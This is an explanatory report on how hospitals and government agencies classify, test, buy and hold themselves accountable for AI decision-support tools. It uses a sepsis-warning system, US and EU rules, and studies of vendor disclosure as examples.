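# How organisations structure learning, testing and accountability when adopting AI for high-stakes decisions

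## What changes when an institution relies on AI for serious decisions

Hospitals, benefits agencies, police forces, banks and armed forces use AI tools to inform high-stakes decisions, meaning those that can seriously affect a person's health, safety, liberty, rights or livelihood. The tool is typically a decision-support system, which is software that gives a score, alert, ranking or recommendation to a person or office that then decides. An outside company usually built it, and the institution often cannot see how it works. The institution still has to choose which uses to allow, find out whether the tool works on its own cases, and explain its actions when someone is harmed.

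Sepsis is an overwhelming immune response to an infection that can lead to organ failure and death. Antibiotics work well if doctors start them early. But the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses, and each hour of delay can reduce survival by 8%, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. In September 2025 Cleveland Clinic (2025), a non-profit hospital group based in Ohio, announced that thirteen of its hospitals were using a sepsis-warning tool from the company Bayesian Health, and that more would follow. The software reads each patient's electronic record as laboratory results, vital signs and other data come in. When the estimated risk crosses a threshold, the software flags the record "Sepsis Risk High", and a nurse or doctor decides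 what to do.

Bayesian Health is the provider, or vendor, that makes and sells the tool, and Cleveland Clinic is the deployer, the institution that uses it. The tool is a commercial off-the-shelf product, which means it is sold ready-made to many buyers, who can configure it but not redesign it. Most of what a buyer can change is the work around the software. At MemorialCare, another hospital group that uses the tool, the algorithm remained the vendor's. Staff from the emergency departments, wards and intensive care units designed new routines with the vendor, and clinicians approved them before the launch, as MedCity News reported in *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026).

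Cleveland Clinic has closer ties to its vendor than most buyers do. It has invested in Bayesian Health and plans to develop more products with it, which is a reason to read its figures with some care. In a pilot on more than 3,330 patients at its Fairview hospital, it found that the tool gave a tenth as many false alerts as the older fixed-criteria alarms and identified 46% more cases. These are big improvements in alerts, but hospitals buy such tools to save patients, and these figures don't measure that.

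### Counting a tool's errors

A warning tool can flag a patient who does not have the complication (a false positive) or miss one who does (a false negative). Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have the complication. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags. At 80% sensitivity, it flags 160 of the 200 and misses 40. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the tool correctly leaves unflagged. At 90% specificity, it does not flag 8,820 of the other 9,800 patients and raises false alarms for 980.

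| | Has the complication | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A nurse who sees a flag wants to know something else: how likely is it that this patient really is ill? The answer is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Here it is 160 out of 1,140, or 14%. About six alerts in seven are false, even though 80% and 90% sound like good marks, because the healthy patients outnumber the sick ones by 49 to 1 and a small error rate among them swamps the true cases. With *p* for the share of patients who have the complication, the general formula is:

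positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

If a hospital used the same tool only on a group in which 20% of patients had the complication, 67% of alerts would be correct. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The tool in the example classifies 89.8% of patients correctly, while a tool that never raised an alarm would classify 98% of them correctly but miss every patient with the complication.

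The made-up numbers are close to real ones. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Bayesian Health's tool, and published the company's summary of its test with the decision. The test covered 7,732 hospital stays at four hospitals. The tool flagged 185 of the 233 stays with sepsis within 24 hours of onset (79.4%) and left 6,715 of the 7,499 stays without sepsis unflagged (89.5%). Sepsis occurred in about 3% of stays, and 11.7% of flags were right. Cleveland Clinic's announcement cited earlier research on the vendor's system in which physicians confirmed one in three flagged cases. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different patients and different ways of counting. But a head nurse who relied on the Cleveland Clinic figure would expect two false alarms for every real case, rather than the seven or eight implied by the company's summary.

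An institution can't decide from the arithmetic alone whether 14% is acceptable, because the answer depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false sepsis alarm leads to an examination, perhaps some needless antibiotics, and staff who are slightly less patient with the next alarm. A patient whose sepsis is missed can die, so a hospital may reasonably accept many false alarms. If a tool that flags benefit claims for suspected fraud had the same numbers, the 980 would be people whose payments may stop while an official looks into them.

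### Why the deployer cannot see inside

A system is opaque when its deployer cannot inspect the reasons for its outputs. Trade secrecy, lack of expertise and the nature of the model can each cause this, and addressing one cause does little to address the others.

Because of trade secrecy, the deployer may not know which patients' data the vendor used for training, how much weight each input carries, or why the threshold sits where it does. Bayesian Health's public summary gives the number of inputs, 115, and their broad categories, which include medications and orders for specialist consultations, but not their weights. A doctor who suspects sepsis will order drugs and call in colleagues, so if the algorithm relies heavily on such orders, some flags will only confirm what doctors already suspect. A hospital cannot read the formula to find out, but it can check whether the flags come before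 or after treatment. Cleveland Clinic did this at Fairview and found a seven-fold increase over the older alarms in the number of cases with an alert before the first antibiotics.

Disclosure alone does not help a deployer that lacks expertise, because nobody on its staff can tell what the documents mean for their own wards. An untrained reader could misread the public FDA file in at least two places. The company's target was for the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity (the range of values compatible with the data) to exceed 80%. The interval ran from 74.2% to 84.6%, so the tool missed the target, but the FDA cleared it on the evidence as a whole. The company also found no statistically significant differences in performance by race, gender, age or ethnicity. But there were only 233 septic stays to divide among all those groups, so the test could easily have missed a moderate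 difference. A purchasing committee without a statistician might take the finding as proof that the tool works equally well for everyone.

The complexity of a model can prevent the deployer from knowing why it produced a particular output. When machine learning combines 115 inputs, there may be no short, true explanation of why one patient's risk crossed the threshold and the next patient's did not, and the engineers who built the system may be no better able to give one. Bayesian Health's application shows clinicians a summary of factors "potentially contributing" to a flag, worded cautiously because such summaries are usually approximations. A better contract can loosen trade secrecy and hiring can supply expertise, but when the model is inscrutable, the deployer's main recourse is to test how the tool behaves.

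Under US law, decision-support software for clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA takes the view that software for critical, time-sensitive tasks fails this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. A sepsis alarm seems to clearly fit that description. Yet MedCity News reported that many sepsis tools have run as general decision support without any FDA review, and Cleveland Clinic had Bayesian Health's product in thirteen hospitals seven months before the FDA cleared it. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a regulator has examined a tool just because other hospitals use it. Even clearance is "only the floor", according to Bayesian Health's founder, Suchi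 Saria, since a flag affects patients only if it changes what clinicians do.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than common usage, which applies the word to almost anything good about an institution, and one can check whether an arrangement meets it. The forum can be a court, an auditor or inspector, a professional tribunal, a parliament, or in some cases the press. The consequences need not be formal. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still secure redress, and bad publicity can end a career. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible,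 whether or not they follow in a given case.

Much of what institutions offer as accountability does not meet this definition. A hospital that publishes its tool's error rates on a website is being transparent, which Bovens regards as a precondition for accountability, but no particular body has to examine the figures and nobody has to answer for them. An ethics committee falls short in much the same way if managers may ignore its advice without explanation.

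AI makes the first part of the relationship, explaining and justifying, harder. Suppose a patient dies of sepsis that the staff recognised too late. Without the tool, a tribunal could ask the doctor what the signs were and why they did not arouse suspicion. With it, part of the honest answer may be that no flag appeared, and the doctor cannot say why. The questions then have to go to the institution: why did it rely on this tool, what did it know about the 40 cases in 200 that such a tool misses, and what had it told the staff to do when the screen stayed quiet? (Who is held responsible when the vendor, the hospital and the doctor all had a hand in the harm is a further matter.)

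Government faces the same difficulty on a large scale. According to Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. They classed 445 of these as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Caputo argues that overseers cannot meaningfully review, contest or punish an action if they cannot understand it or cannot tell which official or institution took it. Caputo does not oppose AI in government, but proposes that agencies document the purpose, testing and versions of each system. Caputo thinks courts and the public could then use AI themselves to examine records that are now too long for anyone to read.

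### Correcting an error and questioning the rule

Bovens names learning as one of the standards for judging an accountability arrangement. By that standard, an inquiry that punishes a nurse but leaves the ward unchanged would do badly. The American organisational theorist Chris Argyris spent his career studying what it takes for an institution, as distinct from the people in it, to learn, and did much of that work with Donald Schön. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Argyris (1982) wrote that an organisation learns to the extent that it identifies and corrects errors. Argyris and Schön used the term single-loop learning for correction that leaves the rule itself unquestioned, as when a thermostat set to 68 degrees turns the heat on or off. In double-loop learning, the organisation also revises the norm, policy or goal that produced the error, which in the thermostat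 example would mean reconsidering whether 68 degrees was the right setting.

If nurses at the hospital with 980 false alarms complain, the hospital might raise the alert threshold. With this single-loop correction, false alarms fall and missed cases probably rise above 40. The hospital might instead ask whether the software should watch every patient or only those whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, which is how an earlier FDA-authorised product works. It might also ask whether to judge the tool by the cases it flags or by how soon patients get antibiotics. These questions open the policy itself to revision, and they are more awkward to raise because they challenge a decision someone made.

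Argyris thought that organisations are poor at questioning their goals and that their information systems, quality checks and audits do not help, because all are designed for single-loop learning, which corrects errors but leaves the goals unchanged. One of his examples is a large newspaper whose top managers were caught up in rivalry and believed that a clearer structure and tighter financial reporting would solve the problem. A year after they had both, some errors had gone, but the harder ones were now hidden in the new financial system. A hospital that tracks its sepsis tool on a dashboard runs a similar risk, because the dashboard will show when sensitivity drops below target but not whether the target was a bad one. The evidence for Argyris's wider theory of why people avoid such questions is thinner than its fame suggests. According to the profile *Chris Argyris* on the education site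 infed, he and close associates did most of the research.

The same profile quotes Argyris and Schön's remark that if a discovery does not enter the organisation's memory, only the individual has learned. This applies directly to AI tools. For example, Bayesian Health has not validated its tool for patients who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, and a nurse may work out from experience that flags on such patients mean little. Unless someone writes this down and changes the routine, the hospital will lose that knowledge when the nurse leaves.

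### The order of the tasks

Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 health professionals for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* and found that trust in AI depended on local testing, transparency, the institution's endorsement and clear accountability. The institution has to provide almost all of these. The sample was small, and participants did not need direct experience of AI tools, so the interviews are evidence of what clinicians would want, not of what makes a tool safe. Abu Assab and colleagues also describe safe use as a lifecycle rather than a single act of adoption.

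An institution first has to decide which uses of AI are serious enough for the strictest checks, because it cannot scrutinise a tool that schedules cleaners as closely as a sepsis alarm. It then buys the tool under a contract that largely determines what it will be able to find out later. It tests the tool on its own cases before anyone relies on it, and keeps monitoring it afterwards, since patients, records and software all change. All of this requires staff who can interpret the results. The people who receive the tool's output have to review it, with enough time and knowledge to disagree. When something goes wrong, the institution has to answer to a body that can question it, and then learn from the failure, which may mean reclassifying the use. These tasks overlap in practice, and a hospital that hires its first statistician only when monitoring begins will have signed the contract without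 that expertise.

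## Deciding which uses need the strictest checks

Under most AI governance frameworks, an institution lists every use of AI it has or plans, and sorts the uses by how much harm they could do. Each class requires certain evidence before a tool runs, such as test results or an assessment of who might be hurt. An official then approves the use, waives a requirement or stops the use. The list matters more than it may seem, because an institution can't classify tools it doesn't know about, and a department can acquire an AI feature simply by updating software it already had.

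Organisations usually need to classify each use of AI rather than the software itself. A language model that is harmless when it drafts canteen menus may be dangerous when it summarises disability claims for the official who decides them.

### The US federal rule

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, sets the rules for US federal agencies' use of AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum also known by its number, M-25-21. Most of the memorandum urges agencies to adopt AI faster, and its strict requirements apply only to high-impact AI.

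AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
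- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

A use stays in the category even if a human makes the final decision, but it can fall outside if the tool's output is not the "principal basis" for that decision. To limit arguments about this, OMB lists fifteen kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers, detecting benefit fraud, and hiring or firing federal staff. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must submit a written finding to the chief AI officer, a post every agency must fill. The chief AI officer can reverse the finding at any time, and the agency must publish a summary of the finding.

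Every high-impact use needs seven minimum practices:

1. The agency tests the tool before deployment, under conditions that reflect real use. If it cannot see the vendor's code or data, it must find another way, for example by querying the tool and observing the outputs.
2. It completes an impact assessment, which covers the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the tool comments on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.
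3. It monitors the tool for harm and for changes in the software, the data or the setting.
4. It trains and assesses the operators on that particular system.
5. It provides human oversight suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. It gives people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. It lets users and the public send feedback, where appropriate, and takes that feedback into account.

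None of the seven sets a maximum error rate. An agency hospital could use a sepsis alarm that is wrong six times in seven and still comply fully, as long as it had tested the tool, recorded the result and had an official sign off. No single limit would suit every use, but without one, the official who signs largely decides whether a tool is accurate enough.

A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific system, but only after finding in writing that the practice would do more harm than good to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably hamper the agency's critical work. The officer cannot delegate this power and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary, and recertify the waiver every year. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt in or out when possible, and the agency applies the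 practices where practicable. OMB does not specify how many months a limited pilot can last or how many people it can involve.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue it. This duty gives the scheme its force, but the memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a person who lost a benefit gains no new claim against the agency for skipping an assessment. In Bovens's terms, the main forum is OMB, which can demand the documents.

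### What agencies did by the deadline

*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, an April 2026 article from the government technology news site FedScoop, reports what 28 agencies had done when its reporters contacted them. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It had also retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. This is mildly encouraging, because a rule that can require agencies to stop using a tool should lead to some withdrawals. However, the deadline no longer applies to a tool that returns to pre-deployment.

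Other agencies reclassified uses they had labelled high-impact. The Department of Energy had two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and relabelled both as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with an AI records-management system, and its one remaining deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The original label for Copilot may have been overcautious, because it is a general office assistant and its output seems unlikely to be the principal basis for a decision about anybody's rights. But unless an agency gives its reasons, readers of its inventory cannot tell whether it reclassified a use to correct a mistake or to avoid the requirements.

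The Energy Department also had one of the few waivers in use. It exempted a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned from independent review. Yet the inventory classed the tool as not high-impact, and a tool in that class needs no waiver. Whoever filled in the form was apparently unsure which rules applied.

Some agencies' inventories left out information or did not match the agency's statements. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed monitoring protocols as still in progress and no completed independent review. The State Department's inventory did not include information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The General Services Administration published an inventory without risk levels, so readers could not tell which of its tools needed the practices.

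The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither replied nor posted an updated inventory. Justice and Homeland Security can deprive people of their liberty. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their faces against a database. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, which explains some of the delay. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that the previous administration had issued similar requirements in March 2024, so agencies had in effect had two years to prepare.

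These departments may have done the work without reporting it. The nine completed fields at Veterans Affairs show that someone entered an answer for each practice, but give little indication of whether the tests were any good.

### What Europe requires of deployers

The European Union writes much of the classification into law. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring, defines a high-risk class, places light transparency duties on some other uses, and leaves most AI unregulated. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains, in a timeline updated in October 2026, that a system can enter the high-risk class by two routes. One is product safety, which covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks, including many medical devices. The other is a list of sensitive uses,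 such as credit scoring, sorting job applications and remote biometric identification.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for the product-safety route. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and by October 2026 had published one of the standards, on quality management.

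Older systems get a further exemption. If a vendor put a model of a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies of the same model sold later. A private bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring product in 2029 that first went on sale in early 2027 and have none of the high-risk duties. For public authorities and their vendors the exemption is temporary, and they must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

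Once the rules apply, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people with the authority to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the market surveillance authority. It must also tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. A public authority may not use a system that should be in the EU database but isn't. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following their existing rules on internal governance. This avoids duplicate work, but it makes the duty only as strong as those rules.

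Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and those who use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. It covers only systems from the list of sensitive uses, with an exception for critical infrastructure, so a hospital would not need an assessment for a sepsis alarm that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that national authorities may demand more than Article 27 does, whereas the rules for vendors are uniform across the EU.

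A vendor can also take its system out of the high-risk class by declaring that the system, although on the list, poses no significant risk. It must document that assessment before selling the system and register the system publicly, and the July amendment shortened the registration form. The deployer thus inherits a label from a company that saves money when the label is milder. In the United States, the agency chooses the label and does the work that follows from it, so the same incentive to choose a milder label arises inside the agency.

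Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendment postponed the problem without fixing it. The second criticism is largely right about the core duties, since the main change for deployers is the date they apply. It is harder to judge whether those duties are excessive before anyone has had to carry them out.

### Scored and voluntary frameworks

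Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. A department that wants to automate all or part of an administrative decision answers questions about the system, the decision and the people affected. The answers produce a score that sets one of four impact levels. Higher levels carry stricter requirements, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. Safeguards that the department reports can lower the score. Using the questionnaire is more consistent than asking an official whether an effect is "significant", but the department still assesses its own project.

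The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its four functions roughly mean setting up responsibilities (govern), working out what a system will do and to whom (map), testing it (measure) and acting on the results (manage). The framework has no compulsory risk classes and no enforcer. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is also voluntary, but an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so a certified vendor can still sell a tool that performs badly on a particular hospital's patients.

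| Framework | Who must follow it | Who sets the class | What it leaves to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies, with national security exceptions | The agency | Acceptable error rates, test methods, the size of a "limited" pilot |
| EU AI Act | Vendors and deployers | The law, with an exit for vendors | How to organise oversight, what local evidence is enough |
| Canada's assessment | Federal departments that automate decisions | A score from the department's answers | The accuracy of those answers |
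| NIST framework | Nobody | The institution | The classes, the thresholds and the power to stop a use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose it | The institution | How well any particular tool must perform |

The last column leaves a lot to discretion, and Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, shows how much this can matter. Yorke analysed 37 British and EU documents on how public bodies should check AI. Both sets call for testing before use, monitoring and human review, but they leave organisations to choose most of the measures and pass marks. One British framework's example threshold is that reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The EU Act requires a vendor to fix its measures and thresholds in advance without specifying them, and for many of the listed uses the vendor assesses its own system. The British documents make the public body responsible for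 more of the checking. Yet a British template for public transparency records allows the model specification to be left blank for some off-the-shelf products, even though buyers know least about these products.

Yorke also ran an experiment in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. It did this under eight reasonable set-ups that differed in such things as the wording of the prompt. Accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, was almost the same each time, between 68.2% and 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the set-up. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. Yorke then applied a kind of rule that official guidance recommends, which sends uncertain outputs to a human.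 With the same cut-off, the rule flagged 0.9% of outputs (about 11 questions) under one set-up and 41.0% (about 490) under another.

The experiment covered only one task and one model, nobody's benefits depended on the labels, and the score used in the review rule may not have reflected the model's confidence in its final answer. Still, it illustrates how an organisation that chooses its own measure, exclusions and review rule can make the same system look mediocre or respectable, possibly without meaning to. A framework that requires testing therefore also needs to require the organisation to write down why it chose that test and what it left out.

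### Gates inside a hospital

National rules give little guidance on when someone at a particular hospital should reject a tool. Duke University Health System in North Carolina built a process for this, with checkpoints throughout a tool's life that it can pass only with reviewers' approval. After development, a model enters a silent trial, in which it runs on live cases but clinicians do not see its output. It then moves to limited clinical use, where staff measure its effect, and then to general use. According to Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, the process covered 52 models when Duke's staff described it in print. It can therefore handle a real workload, although the count does not show whether patients do better.

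Hussein and colleagues reviewed published frameworks for hospital AI and collected the recurring recommendations. Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Duke, set out a roadmap with similar gates in *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*. Together, the review and the roadmap give a reasonable picture of what a hospital should ask for at each gate.

| Gate | Evidence the reviewers need |
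|---|---|
| Before choosing a tool | The clinical problem, how staff handle it now, a measurable aim, and a map of the workflow the tool would enter |
| Before a pilot | Signs that the training data resemble the hospital's patients, results on its own past cases, and a silent trial |
| Before general use | Experience from bedside teams, trained users, a channel for reporting errors, and a check on the number of alerts |
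| After 30 and 90 days, then quarterly | Accuracy overall and by patient group, how often staff override the tool, near misses, drift, and limits that trigger action |

Both groups want a committee of clinicians, data specialists and patient representatives to oversee this. Cary and colleagues insist that it include nurses, who often turn an alert into action and can see when a tool adds work for no benefit. They also want the committee to exist before the hospital selects or pilots any tool. Deciding who on the committee can refuse a tool is harder. Cary and colleagues note that the US National Academy of Medicine's code of conduct for health AI does not specify who holds these decision rights, so each hospital must write them into the committee's charter. If the charter is vague, the executive who signed the purchase order will probably decide.

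Cost is the other obstacle. Hussein and colleagues found that most frameworks suit large academic hospitals with their own statisticians and software staff. They propose five levels of maturity, so that a small hospital can aim for a level it can afford. This is sensible, but sepsis is just as dangerous at a small hospital, which may also use the same software. Expecting less of that hospital is safe only if it also uses fewer dangerous tools or borrows expertise from elsewhere.

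### Does classification reward relabelling?

All of these schemes give teams an incentive to place their tools in a lower class. A team whose tool lands in the top class must test it, document it, find a reviewer and wait, but may have to do almost none of this if the tool lands one class lower. People respond to that incentive, often sincerely, because they know their own tool, think it is fine, and can interpret "principal basis" in more than one way. The Energy Department and EPA reclassifications are consistent with this worry, though they do not confirm it.

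Checking every use strictly would mean that nobody gains from labelling a use as lower-risk, but it would overload reviewers. Caputo reports inventory figures showing that only about one federal use in eight is high-impact, so strict review of everything would give the same reviewers about eight times as many files. A tool that might catch sepsis earlier would wait behind one that sorts email, and reviewers would read each file less carefully. This argument rests more on arithmetic than on observed delays, but capacity already looks short. Hussein and colleagues cite findings that most US hospitals use predictive models, while only two-thirds check them for accuracy and half for bias.

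Applying equally strict checks to every AI use would not end the relabelling, because teams that wanted to avoid review could argue instead that their systems don't count as AI. OMB's memorandum, for example, excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and its definition of an AI system leaves out common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

So sorting by risk is the better approach, but the institution has to make downgrades visible and require some effort to get one. OMB does this in part by requiring written reasons when an official takes a use out of one of the fifteen presumed categories. An agency could require the same for every downgrade, publish the reasons, and have someone other than the tool's sponsor sign them. Having more than two classes would also help. Under a scale like Canada's, dropping a level removes only some duties,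 so there is less to gain from arguing over the boundary.

None of this catches a use that its owner labelled low-risk from the start, because reviewers see only the high-risk files. Someone has to review low-risk uses too. A hospital could pick ten of them at random every quarter and check what each one actually does. This would take a few days and might uncover, for example, a claims-summarising tool that somebody had registered as office software.

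## What buyers of commercial AI products cannot see or change

When a hospital or agency buys a commercial off-the-shelf AI tool, the vendor holds much of the evidence the buyer demands before approving it, and most of the means of fixing any faults. An organisation that builds its own tool can inspect how it works.

### What the buyer controls

A buyer usually decides which data go into the product, what threshold triggers a flag, who sees the output and what they do next. The vendor usually decides which data to train the model on, what outcome it predicts, which kind of model to use and when to update it.

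The threshold is the buyer's most powerful setting, but moving it only trades missed cases against false alarms. If the model scores a young patient with sepsis below a healthy old one, no single threshold gets both right. (A deployer can make some corrections for fairness without access to the model.)

| The vendor decides | So the deployer cannot | It can still |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Check whether the model learned from people like its own | Test on its own recent cases |
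| Outcome predicted | Retrain the model on the outcome it cares about | Compare scores with that outcome, if it records it |
| Kind of model | Try a simpler model, or see whether an equally good one would disagree | Compare the product with rivals and with current practice |
| Timing of updates | Hold the tool still during a test | Ask for notice and log version numbers |

A hospital that does not know what data a model was trained on cannot rule out that the data included the cases it plans to use for testing. This can easily happen if the vendor got its records from a network the hospital belongs to. The test would then partly measure what the model memorised and overstate how well it works on new patients. The hospital can avoid this by testing only on cases recorded after training ended, provided the vendor discloses that date.

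The outcome a tool was trained to predict is probably the hardest limit for a buyer to work around. Suppose a benefits agency buys a fraud tool that the vendor trained on cases in which investigators had found fraud. In each of two districts, 2% of claims are fraudulent. Investigators checked half the claims in the first district and a tenth in the second, and caught all the fraud in the claims they checked. The records therefore show fraud in 1% of claims in the first district and 0.2% in the second, so the model learns that the first is five times as risky, although the true rates are the same. If the agency tests the tool against its own investigation records, the tool will appear accurate because those records have the same bias. Investigating a random sample of claims in both districts would expose the error. But the agency could only patch it, for example by setting a different threshold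 in each district, because a proper repair requires retraining the model on a better outcome.

The choice of model can change individual results even when it barely affects accuracy. In Yorke's experiment, eight set-ups with nearly the same accuracy gave different labels to almost a quarter of the questions. The buyer of a finished product sees only the results of the set-up the vendor picked, and so can't tell a claimant whether an equally accurate one would also have flagged their file.

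If a model's false alarms double in March, the cause may be a new kind of patient, a change in how nurses record temperature, or an update to the model. A hospital that doesn't know when the model changed may spend weeks looking for the cause on its own wards. Its earlier tests were also done on the old version, so institutions need to re-test after updates.

### What vendors disclose when asked

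Buyers can ask vendors for information they cannot see, and many now use a standard form to do so. The GovAI Coalition, which US state and local governments set up in 2023, publishes an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and governance. More than 300 public bodies have used it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed sheets and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the sheets on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology.

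Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score for that. On training data, 22 of the 39 got the lowest score, meaning they gave little or no relevant information. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" without saying what the images showed. Another ten sheets named the type of data, such as old project files from municipal permitting departments, but rarely said which places or people the data came from.

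Vendors were no more open about performance. Twenty-one of the 39 sheets contained no results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure that the vendor could have reported. When vendors gave numbers, they usually called the test data "internal" or "proprietary". One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can do little with such a figure without knowing which cases were tested and what the errors were. Another vendor answered the performance question by citing a 70 to 90% cut in the time staff spend writing reports, which measures time saved rather than mistakes.

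The vendors gave several reasons for writing so little. Anything they send to a public agency may be released through a public-records request, and they feared that competitors would read it. One said of the company's methods, "that's our edge". The coalition also publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them as advertising. Some officials encourage this, including one who told the researchers that they cared only about how the product solved the problem, not about the programming. Many vendors also build on another company's model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and don't know what went into it.

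These obstacles need different remedies. A confidentiality agreement, which a buyer can insist on, would ease much of a vendor's fear of competitors. It would not help if the vendor never had the information, because the buyer would then have to get it from a company with which it has no contract.

Kuehnert and colleagues nonetheless argue that the sheets are useful for starting a conversation, because even an incomplete one shows the buyer what to ask about. When a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official can ask who does the review, how often, and what happens to the result. One privacy specialist at a city agency recalled a vendor that answered imperfectly but honestly because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the questions weren't a "gotcha".

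The interviews make it plausible that vague sheets lead to better answers later, but the study did not follow purchases to check. The researchers had also volunteered in the coalition, which may have made them judge it more favourably. And vendors must complete a sheet to join the coalition, so some may have done the minimum. Whether or not the conversations work, the scores are reason enough for a buyer not to treat the sheet as a technical evaluation, and to add audits, pilots or tests of its own. Kuehnert and colleagues also suggest that governments tell each other about their experience with a product, which would take little effort and wouldn't depend on the vendor's candour.

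### How AI arrives without a purchase review

An official can send a vendor 23 questions only if they know that the institution is about to acquire AI. Purchasing departments normally find out because somebody wants to spend a large sum on something new, but an institution can acquire AI without spending a large sum or buying anything new.

The least visible way for AI to enter an institution is through an update to software it already has. A benefits agency may have bought its case-management system years ago, under a contract that lets the vendor improve the product. The vendor then adds a button that summarises a claimant's file, and a busy official starts reading the summary instead of the file. The agency now uses AI in decisions about people's income, but no one has a reason to review the new feature because the agency didn't buy anything.

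Most institutions let managers pay by card for purchases below a spending limit, without competitive bids or legal advice, so small purchases avoid review. Vendors often price AI tools per user per month, and a licence for a team of ten may fall well under the limit. The limit protects the budget reasonably well, but a tool's price is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A cheap transcription tool can reverse the meaning of a sentence in a psychiatric assessment by dropping the word "not".

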